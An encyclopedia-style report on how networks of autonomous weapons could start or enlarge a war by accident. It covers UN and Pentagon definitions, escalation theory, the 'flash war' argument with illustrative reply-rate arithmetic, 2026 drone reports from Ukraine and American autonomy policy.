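# Accidental war and rapid escalation between networks of autonomous weapons

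## Autonomous weapons, escalation and what counts as an accident

In an accidental war between autonomous weapons, the armed machines of two rival states, each set to react to the other, would begin exchanging fire before either government had decided to fight. Analysts call the fastest form a flash war, in which automated systems start or enlarge a war by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. No war on record began this way. The concern combines a debate about machines that choose their own targets with a much older one about how crises between states escalate, and both debates use ordinary words in narrow senses.

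### What makes a weapon autonomous

For about ten years, governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted a description by consensus. The description covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target, with death as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the text in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

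Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not on what it was designed for or mainly does. The group's chair put this understanding on record shortly before the adoption, and it appears in a United Nations transcript of the session. The group had considered proposals to use design purpose or main function as the test and rejected them. An air-defence battery that can kill a pilot unaided is therefore an autonomous weapon even if its crew has only ever used it against drones.

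The chair also explained how much of the choice a person must make for a system to fall outside the description. Officers select the target when they choose a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, but if they name only a class of objects, the weapon selects which members of that class to attack.

The United States has had its own definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012. The current version, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, describes a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text had "human operator", but removing "human" makes little difference because the department defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US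 Congress, points out that the definition depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. This makes the definition broad, and *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that definitions of this type include mundane systems that have existed for decades.

The American and UN wordings differ in borderline cases but share a core, which the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) identifies as the capacity to select a target without a person. They also distinguish a chosen target from a class of targets in much the same way. For the Pentagon, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but a model of aircraft is not.

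The UN description requires death as a result, while the American directive also covers non-lethal force and attacks on equipment. They also differ on intention. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It includes "fire and forget" missiles in that class, even though their safe use depends on crews launching them when nothing else is in the seeker's view. It is less clear how a test that ignores intention would class such missiles.

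Networks are the hardest case for deciding what counts as part of a weapon. Earlier UN drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded loosely connected equipment. In Sari's example, a weather station may feed data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The chair thought the final wording meant the same as the old. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire, with different parts doing each job the next time. It may then be impossible to settle in advance what makes up "the weapon".

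The wording of the American directive may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them from scratch.

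From here on, "autonomous weapon" means a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This follows the UN wording but doesn't require that the weapon kill people, because two uncrewed fleets could sink each other's vessels and bring their governments to the edge of war before the first human casualty.

### Automatic devices and advisory software

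An automatic device gives a fixed response to a simple trigger, as a land mine does when someone steps on it. An autonomous system compares what its sensors detect with a stored model of the world, so its behaviour varies with its surroundings in ways its operators may be unable to list beforehand. The researcher Heather Roff, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, complained that automated and autonomous weapons are often hard to tell apart, and that "select" in the American definition might mean no more than "detect". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by following fixed rules can meet that definition. The distinction is less important for accidental war, because a crude system that fires by itself can start an exchange just as well as an advanced one.

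Decision-support software merges sensor data, flags possible targets and ranks them, but an officer decides whether to give the order. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon with these functions still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. CSIS argues that this distinction is outdated and that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That argument has some merit, but the distinction is worth keeping here because faulty decision-support software leads to an attack by giving an officer a wrong picture, while a faulty autonomous weapon fires without an officer's decision.

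Armed forces can also link many machines together. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by shared rules, without an operator steering each one. The Internet of Military Things is a network of sensors, vehicles, weapons and other devices that exchange data for military use.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

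A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous. The Pentagon calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and its design must let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon with a human in the loop corresponds only roughly to the semi-autonomous class, because one approval for a semi-autonomous weapon can cover a whole group of targets.

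"Human in the loop" is an informal term that never appears in US defence policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before Directive 3000.09 was revised in 2023. The directive instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment hours before the weapon fires, when choosing where to switch it on and what to let it attack.

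A weapon can also switch between levels of autonomy. The directive provides for systems with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so a battery could wait for approval in quiet times and fire by itself once its commander expects a mass attack. A supervisor who is formally on the loop may also be unable to supervise effectively, for example with three seconds to react and forty tracks on the screen.

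### One drone, three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, including the step from peace to war. Strategists classify it by what the people responsible intended. In a hypothetical example, two neighbouring states are in a dispute over a strait. The northern state flies a surveillance drone along the border every morning, and one morning an air-defence battery in the southern state destroys it.

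Suppose the southern defence minister ordered the shot to show that the flights had to stop. The minister expected the north to be angry but thought sending the message was worth it. This is deliberate escalation, because the minister knowingly raised the level of the conflict.

Now suppose there was no such order. The crew, acting within its standing authority, fired at what looked like one of the cheap camera drones that both sides had been shooting down for months. The aircraft carried the radar that the northern state used to watch for missile launches, and its generals took the loss as an attempt to blind them before an attack. The crew hit what it aimed at, but it did not know that it was crossing a line that mattered to the other side. This makes the escalation inadvertent.

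In another version, the battery has a human on the loop when low sunlight flashes off the drone's wing. An infrared sensor registers the flash as the heat of a rocket motor, the software classifies the drone as an incoming missile, and the launcher fires before the supervisor can stop it. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a misread sensor, and here nobody ordered an attack on a surveillance drone. It would still be accidental if the supervisor had looked at the false reading and approved the shot, because the supervisor would have been approving an attack on a missile that did not exist.

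The sunlight case fits the Pentagon's definition of an "unintended engagement", a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The case of the crew that mistook the radar aircraft for a camera drone is harder to classify, because if its orders were to shoot down any northern drone, it carried them out. Better sensors and more testing can make unintended engagements rarer, but they do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, since a weapon that works perfectly can still destroy something the other side cannot bear to lose.

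Accidents can also happen when no part has broken. Directive 3000.09 lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. The directive accepts that some accidents will remain. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out missions, and it expressly rejects minimizing the risk by never firing.

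Autonomy makes it harder to distinguish inadvertent from accidental, because somebody always switched the machine on. Suppose the southern commander had set the battery to destroy every uncrewed aircraft within ten kilometres. Nobody would have picked out this drone, but the battery would have done what the commander intended by destroying it. It makes sense to call that inadvertent if the commander misjudged what the shot would mean to the north, and to keep "accidental" for cases where the machine hits something people did not mean it to attack.

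In all of these cases, the northern government sees the same thing, a drone vanishing from the radar, and has to guess why. The danger of a wrong guess depends partly on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis.

A little arithmetic shows the idea. Say the northern leaders expect a war to cost them 100 aircraft if the south strikes first and 60 if they do. If they wait, they lose the 100 only if an attack is really coming. On those numbers, striking first looks better as soon as they put the chance of an attack above 60 percent, and a destroyed radar aircraft could push their estimate past that. Now let them build shelters that cut the loss from being struck first to 60 as well. No estimate, however alarming, now gives them a gain from striking first. If the same holds for the south, the crisis is stable. (Real leaders care about more than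 aircraft, and they rarely know any of these numbers.)

### How much error makes a war accidental

Between the destruction of a drone and the start of a war, somebody usually makes a decision, such as to retaliate, mobilise or refuse an apology. If any decision by a leader meant that a war was not accidental, almost the only accidental wars would be those that machines fought out before leaders heard of them. But counting every war preceded by a mistake as accidental would include most wars, because somebody misreads something before nearly all of them.

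In the strict sense, an accidental war is one that neither government chose and that would not have occurred without an error or malfunction. If the northern state had already planned an invasion and was waiting for a pretext, the war would have happened even without the flash of sunlight, so it would not be an accident.

Testing whether leaders chose the war is harder. The test is to suppose that the shot was still fired, but both governments knew the truth about it before they acted. The northern leaders chose the war if they would have attacked anyway, because they thought the strait was worth a war or were afraid to look weak. If they attacked only because they believed the south had already started a war, they did not choose it in the relevant sense, even though they gave the order.

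An error here means a fault in a machine, in its data or in how someone handled them. Misjudging how much the other side cares about a radar aircraft is a different kind of mistake, and a war that results from it is better called inadvertent than accidental.

The loose sense drops most of these conditions and covers any war that begins with a mishap or a misunderstanding, whatever the leaders chose to do once they knew the facts. Because both senses are in use, two people can agree about every event that led to a war and still disagree about whether it was an accident.

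Some cases are hard to classify even under the strict sense. Leaders may half suspect a malfunction but strike anyway because waiting seems riskier. The resulting war counts as accidental in the strict sense because they would have held back with full knowledge, but a reader could fairly object that they knowingly took the risk. In this report, "accidental war" has the strict sense unless otherwise noted.

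## The argument that interacting weapons could start a war

### Where the claim came from

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Mark Gubrud, then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, thought human error was only part of the cause. In his view, the crew had relied too heavily on a complicated automated system while under time pressure and facing uncertain warnings of attack, and a war could begin the same way. He was working on arms-control proposals for nanotechnology, and one of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding to kill. He recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* (2016) that people mostly stared when he raised the idea.

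Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) already contains two elements that later versions of the argument rely on, rival forces in close contact and automatic counterattack. It describes two powers whose small armed machines mingle throughout the oceans or in orbit. An attacker can order all its machines to strike at the same instant. The victim's machines may have orders to counterattack automatically, but the alarm cannot spread among them faster than light, and processing it takes even longer. As more machines crowd into the same space, the nearest enemy gets closer, a strike takes less time, and the advantage of striking first grows. Gubrud thought that in such a confrontation "a war would find a way to start itself". However, the paper dealt mostly with deliberate surprise attack, and it assumed self-replicating factories that nobody has built.

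In 2004 Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann called for a ban on "killer robots". By 2016 Gubrud was arguing that networks of autonomous weapons could "accidentally ignite a war" and then "rapidly escalate it out of control". He cited the record of complex software failing in ways its makers did not expect, and thought competing programs that hostile teams had written in secret would be worse.

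The name "flash war" dates from April 2015 at the latest, when it appeared in the Defense One essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. It plays on "flash crash", the name for a few minutes in May 2010 when automated trading helped push American share prices down almost 10 percent. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Alexander Velez-Green as the essay's author.

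Velez-Green's most detailed example involves cyberattacks rather than missiles. Country A breaks into country B's computer networks to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's networks, and A's defences attack B's in return. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset limits, and the defences start retaliating against networks that had nothing to do with the theft. He argued that even people who noticed the escalation early might not stop it, because whichever country switched off its defences first would be exposed to the other.

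Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, treated the danger as a problem of safety engineering. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that the harm a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. A fully autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. An enemy makes such failures harder to manage because it can feed the weapon false data or provoke behaviour it has learned to predict, and the two sides' weapons may interact in ways neither side foresaw. Regulators can suspend trading on a stock exchange, but in war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He repeated the comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article for Foreign Policy, this time using the term "flash war".

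Altmann and Sauer (2017) made the argument most carefully, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They described a severe crisis in which two states have swarms deployed close to each other. The software controlling each swarm has a split second to react to signs of an attack, either by evading or by firing before it loses the chance. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a simple malfunction could then start the shooting. Altmann and Frank Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons. Scharre shared much of their diagnosis but suggested "rules of the road" between rivals and people in the network as a fail-safe.

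The phrase "flash war" has since spread and become looser. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Flash Wars* uses it for a chain in which one automated system reacts to another, which sets off a third. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research centre in Pennsylvania, reasons that if automated trading could get out of control in a tightly regulated market, weapons could do the same on a battlefield. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a scenario in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in 2024. They call it a flash war, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons and the leaders give the order themselves. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability* (2020) objected that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on discussion of AI in future battles.

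### The four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out as a list, but it comes down to four premises.

1. Rival states will post weapons near each other that may fire without a human decision.
2. Some of these weapons will act on a false sign of attack, and nobody can predict or test how the other side's weapons will respond.
3. Nothing will halt the exchange in time.
4. Leaders will then find themselves at war, or will fight on, instead of calling it off.

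States are expected to deploy such weapons to keep up with faster combat. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes the worry that combat will become too fast for people to react in time, making a person in or on the loop a liability. Missile defence has already moved partly in this direction. According to CNAS's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), at least 30 countries had by then deployed defensive systems that could operate autonomously under human supervision.

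Two guns that shoot only at incoming rounds cannot keep a fight going, because neither fires at the other. A sustained exchange requires weapons that attack launchers, ships or vehicles. Altmann and Sauer point out that some advanced "automatic" systems already aim at the source of incoming fire, and two of these could return each other's fire. They also concede that this kind of escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides.

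Even a very reliable weapon will produce some false alarms if it has enough encounters. Scharre gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces by mistake. In a campaign with millions of encounters, it would produce hundreds of such attacks. Weapons that monitor each other across a border for years would also have many encounters, though fewer things would trigger them to fire on a quiet border than on a battlefield.

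The claim that nobody can test the response rests on secrecy. An army can run its own software against itself, but it does not have the enemy's code, and the enemy has good reason to hide it, since an opponent who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Altmann and Sauer go further and argue that it is technically impossible to work out every outcome in advance. They may be right, but an unpredictable response could just as well be mild. Two programs that have never interacted might both refrain from firing. Still, if some pairings of weapons escalate and others don't, secrecy means that neither government will know beforehand which kind it has.

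The argument that nothing will halt the exchange starts from a comparison with the Cold War. American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack, and each time people found the mistake by checking again. They had time to check because bombers would have taken hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes. Altmann and Sauer fear that armed forces competing for speed will give up that time. Scharre proposes keeping people in the network as fail-safes, but Gubrud thinks that role would be demanding. People would have to stay calm while their machines reported an attack, and by the time they had identified a false alarm the weapons might really be fighting.

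If he is right about that, the leaders' task is also harder. Although the first alarm was false, the other side's weapons really did fire on and sink ships afterwards, so an apology has to address those losses as well as the mistake.

The last premise gets the least support in this literature. Gubrud, like Altmann and Sauer, moves quickly from weapons exchanging fire to states at war. Velez-Green's point that neither side dares to stop first comes closest to an argument, but it better explains why operators would keep their defences running than why a president would order an invasion. The premise also covers two situations. In one, the machines do so much damage before anyone intervenes that a war already exists. In the other, leaders decide to fight after a bloody incident. That war is accidental in the strict sense only if the leaders do not know about the error or do not believe the other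 side's account of it.

### Starting a war and enlarging one

Gubrud's sentence contains two conclusions, one about starting a war and one about escalating it, and they need different amounts of support. Altmann and Sauer also distinguish between a step from crisis to war and a step to a higher level of violence within a war.

The argument that interacting weapons could start a war depends on all four premises in their demanding forms, so refuting any one of them defeats it. States must give weapons permission to fire during peacetime, when governments are usually most careful about granting it. Something must produce a false sign of attack. The exchange of fire must then escalate too quickly for the people supervising it to stop it, and leaders with strong reasons to avoid war must fail to do so.

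It is easier to argue that interacting weapons could enlarge a war than that they could start one. Suppose the two states on the strait are already fighting, but only over a few islands. Their forces are in contact and their commanders have relaxed the rules on firing, so the first premise needs little further proof. The northern state sinks a patrol boat on purpose, expecting to lose one in return, and the southern network responds by attacking every vessel in the northern harbour. The second premise now requires no false alarm, only that nobody could have predicted the size of the response. The third premise, that the exchange goes too far before anyone stops it, is still needed in full. But instead of going from peace to war, the leaders only have to fail to limit the fighting to the islands again, which is easier to believe when their people have already been killed.

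So the conclusion about enlarging a war is the better supported of the two. It is also harder to check afterwards, because wars grow for many reasons and nobody can rerun one without the machines. (Altmann and Sauer have a further argument, that cheap swarms which are hard to defend against would tempt states to attack deliberately. A war that began that way would be no accident.)

### A reply-rate illustration

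Whether an exchange of fire escalates rapidly or dies out depends heavily on the average number of shots fired in reply to each shot. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Suppose one weapon fires by mistake, each shot draws two in reply, and the replies come every two seconds. The number of shots doubles with each round of replies, reaching 1,024 in the tenth round, 20 seconds after the mistake. A supervisor who needs half a minute to understand what is happening would be too late to prevent this.

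If each shot draws only 0.8 shots in reply on average, perhaps because some weapons evade instead of firing, the expected total, including the first shot, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The exchange therefore ends after about five shots, even if nobody intervenes.

The exchange grows only if the reply rate is above one. Just above one, growth is slow. At 1.1 replies per shot, the exchange takes about 73 rounds, or nearly two and a half minutes, to reach a thousand shots in a round. A small change in the rules for returning fire could therefore matter more than a large improvement in the supervisor's reaction time. The worry about testing also becomes more specific, because neither side can measure the reply rate without the other side's weapons.

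Exchanges can vary widely in length by chance, even when the average number of replies to each shot is the same. If the number of replies follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.8, about three exchanges in five end after one or two shots, while a few run to dozens. At an average of two replies, roughly one exchange in five still ends by chance. A run of harmless incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the weapons were safe together.

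The model leaves out ammunition limits and the fact that destroyed weapons stop firing back. If the two sides had 500 shots between them, the doubling exchange would use up the last of them in its eighth round, 16 seconds after it began. Ammunition therefore limits what the machines can do without people to rearm them, although 500 shots might be enough for a government to call it a war. The model also leaves out changes in the reply rate during the fight, and it treats every shot as equal, when a hit on a radar could matter far more than one on a decoy.

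### Weapon speed and decision speed

The assumed two-second interval is the part of the illustration that is easiest to challenge. Automation shortens the time a weapon takes to decide, but not the distance to the target. Some people who take flash wars seriously therefore object that travel time, rather than decision time, often sets the pace of a fight, and that in those cases machines will not make it much faster.

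The arithmetic supports them for many weapons. The times here assume that each side replies only after the previous shot arrives, and that deciding takes no time.

| Weapon and distance | One crossing | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Drone at 150 km/h, 10 km | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Drone at 150 km/h, 500 m | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Missile at 1 km/s, 10 km | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |

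Forty minutes is long enough for officers to telephone each other, and perhaps to wake a minister, but two minutes is too short. The drones would have to start about 80 metres apart, or the missiles 2 kilometres apart, for an exchange to keep up the two-second pace of the illustration. This is why Altmann and Sauer specify that the swarms are close together, and why Gubrud worried most about the oceans and space, where rival forces can intermingle. He wrote that the time for a strike along land borders would become extremely short but would not fall towards zero.

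The pessimists' case is stronger if weapons respond when they detect a launch, without waiting for the hit. Both sides could then launch hundreds of drones in the first minute of a fight at a range of 10 kilometres, before anything had landed. Travel time would delay the damage but not the decision to inflict it. How much this matters depends on whether the weapons can be recalled, which may be possible for a drone on a four-minute flight if its radio link is intact.

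The objection is strongest at long range. If a missile needs half an hour to reach another continent, cutting a few seconds from the decision to launch it makes little difference to the pace of the war. The objection is weakest where weapons arrive almost at once, as with cyberattacks, lasers and other directed-energy weapons, and forces at very short range. There the person is the slowest part of the cycle, so removing the person from the decision speeds up the fighting.

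Christian Ruhl, who has written a report on these risks, accepts that physics limits the speed of war but argues that a flash war can make a slower war more likely. In his example, an exchange between two automated cyber defences accidentally spills into a state's nuclear command systems, and the state mistakes the intrusion for preparations for a first strike. The conflict could then unfold at the speed of missiles and cabinet meetings, even though it began with an exchange too fast for people to follow.

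This saves the argument at long range, but the machines now supply a misleading incident, and people with minutes or hours to think turn it into a war. The argument therefore has to show that leaders will misjudge what the machines have done, rather than that nothing can stop the machines.

### Who disputes which premise

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, doubts that armed forces will be as willing to let weapons fire without a human decision as the argument assumes. Some advocates of autonomous weapons reject the idea that machines would rush to answer a false sign of attack. As Altmann and Sauer summarize their case, machines feel no fear and have no instinct for self-preservation, so they could wait before returning fire. Scharre takes the danger seriously but thinks an exchange could be halted, because he believes a person with the power to intervene can stop a failing weapon before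 the damage spreads. Several historians reject the step from a clash to a war because they doubt that wars start by accident at all.

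## Whether armed forces will let machines decide when to fire

Armed forces have let machines fire without a human decision since at least the 1980s, when automatic missile defences were already in service. The first premise requires that they also let machines attack a rival's ships, vehicles or launchers in this way. For a war to start by accident, they must allow such attacks before any war has begun.

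### Jammed links, lost seconds and faster rivals

An operator steers an ordinary attack drone by radio while watching its video, and loses control if the enemy jams the link. Russian and Ukrainian engineers first dealt with this through machine vision. The operator picks a target while the link still works, and software then keeps the drone on course for it. Russia introduced the technique in 2023 with the Lancet-3 drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group. The institute added that such drones still relied on people to tell targets apart.

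Machine vision of this kind doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the operator has seen a target. The commander must then choose between a drone that will probably miss and one that searches for a target on its own. Operators control the second drone only through what they entered before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls human control in such missions an illusion.

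On a warship the crew sits close to the weapon, so a jammed radio link is less of a problem than a lack of time. Suppose the radar detects missiles 20 kilometres away, flying at a kilometre per second. If interception takes the last eight seconds, the crew has 12 seconds to recognise the attack and approve each shot. An officer who takes six seconds per missile can stop only two, so if three arrive together, the third gets through.

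A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure for autonomy, because one person can launch many autonomous drones but can steer very few by hand. Ukraine is running out of soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, predicted that the country would have to win the race for full autonomy by 2027.

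Commanders may also let machines decide when to fire because they expect the enemy to do so. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster but badly. Scharre recalled the remark in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez and compared the danger to high-frequency trading, where each firm has to keep up with the others' speed.

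A rough example shows how such a fear could work. Suppose a commander at war expects to lose 10 extra vehicles to the machines' mistakes after delegating. A commander who keeps human approval would lose no extra vehicles against an enemy that also keeps it, but 40 against one that has delegated. The commander does better to delegate once the chance that the enemy has done so exceeds 25 percent (10 ÷ 40). The enemy's choice may be a software setting that outsiders cannot see, so suspicion alone could push the estimate that high. Yet both commanders would lose less if neither delegated. On these assumptions the race results from distrust, and a promise not to delegate that each side could check would remove the reason for it.

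### Weapons in use at the end of 2026

Automatic defences are the best-documented case of machines deciding when to fire. Scharre explained to Rodriguez that the crew of a US warship can switch its missile defence to a mode in which the system detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself. Armed forces have rarely used these modes in combat. Scharre also mentioned a couple of incidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries attacked their own side.

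Reports of drones that hunt people are newer and less certain. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The article describes the mission as a one-off. A later article by Gerald Mako in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), adds that the drones cut their communications link before they began to search.

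The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He was in a position to know, but he also has a commercial interest in what drones can do. Mako notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make the test hard to verify even for a willing government. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established but quotes the same developer, so the story still depends on one witness.

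The evidence is better for a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen that flew together transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside. The one in the drone that struck held terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. They believe an operator set the petrol station as the destination and the drone then chose something to hit there, such as a propane tank.

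Missing antennas and stored terrain images show only that a drone could reach a programmed place alone, as a cruise missile can. The evidence that it selected a target is its code, and the experts who read the code were Ukrainian, so they belonged to one side in the war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The deaths and the type of hardware are well established. Software probably chose the final target, but that conclusion depends on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code.

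Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the people it killed were not the target it had selected. A person had also limited the drone to a single site, so it had much less choice of target than the ten quadcopters reportedly had.

According to Ukrainian statements reported by Meduza, Russia has tried out autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, disclosed the Crimean tests. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that he expects the war to lead eventually to battles between AI-controlled drones. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), reports that six of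 seven companies passed a Ukrainian trial of drones that detect and strike moving targets, but does not make clear whether an operator had to approve the strikes.

Ukraine's official position is that it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person. This is consistent with the Crimean tests only if testing a weapon against the enemy does not count as fielding it. If a ministry can make that distinction, its official policy is a poor guide to what its forces do.

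In both reported attacks, operators sent drones to a chosen place during a war, and the drones attacked what they found. No drone was reacting to an enemy weapon. The attacks support the claim that armed forces will delegate the choice of target, but they provide little evidence about whether commanders would let machines return fire at other machines.

Outsiders have less evidence about China. It is spending billions on the contest, according to Euromaidan Press, and Lindsay (2023) reports in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that it has commissioned studies and built working prototypes. These reports don't establish which weapons China has in service or what its commanders are allowed to do with them. A prototype that can attack on its own might enter service with orders to wait for human approval. Removing such a restriction from a weapon already in service might require only new software.

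### American policy

Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers strongly believe in keeping a human in the loop. However, Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment and does not define that word. Small Wars Journal reports that in current American practice, AI may help find and rank targets while a person makes the final decision to attack.

Since January 2026 the department's political leaders have pressed for speed. An AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". The strategy also tells them to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification,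 and it demands the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

The strategy contains no rule about who decides to fire. One of its projects will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, and the strategy doesn't specify whether a person must approve the attack. It also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, but the strategy doesn't make clear whether the board could waive the directive's review of new autonomous weapons.

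The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Other budget lines for drones and defences against them bring the request to nearly $74 billion. Congress had not approved any of this when the article appeared, and the money could buy many drones that a person steers.

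The US military is also reorganising for autonomous warfare. US Southern Command set up an autonomous warfare command in April 2026 (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a national command to spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). He promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (quoted in Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*).

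The Pentagon wants to launch the national command by October 2027 but needs Congress to agree. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that planners had deadlines for working out the details. These changes will put many more capable machines into American units. Whether the machines may fire by themselves is a separate decision, which a commander could make later through the rules of engagement.

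### The case for military caution

Michael Horowitz (2026) thinks predictions of dangerous automation often assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work. Modern armed forces test their weapons strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Political leaders want to control how far a conflict escalates, so they too are cautious and avoid arrangements that would limit their options.

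Horowitz writes mainly about nuclear weapons, for which his argument is strongest. No government would tolerate a missile that fires by mistake once in ten thousand alarms. The standard is lower for a cheap drone. Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate, but Russia was launching them in waves and could tolerate many failures. Such drones count as working if enough of them hit something. That reasoning fails at a peacetime border, where the harm from one wrong hit may outweigh the gain from all the right ones, so Horowitz's argument regains much of its strength there.

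Political leaders may also override the caution of their own armed forces. Horowitz remarks in a footnote that reluctant armed forces could clash with leaders who expect wars to be fought at machine speed and want faster adoption. The American strategy of January 2026 fits that description fairly well, since senior leaders are pressing for speed, including from the people who do the testing.

Lindsay doubts whether automation can succeed in war at all. Commercial AI does well where data are plentiful, practice is frequent and rules are stable, whereas wars are rare, confusing and lawless. He revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for automated missile defence. Parnas argued that the system's programmers would have to guess the features of enemy missiles and decoys,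 and could never test the software under realistic conditions. He wrote that military software became reliable only because programmers repaired it in the field, sometimes after travelling to a ship by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

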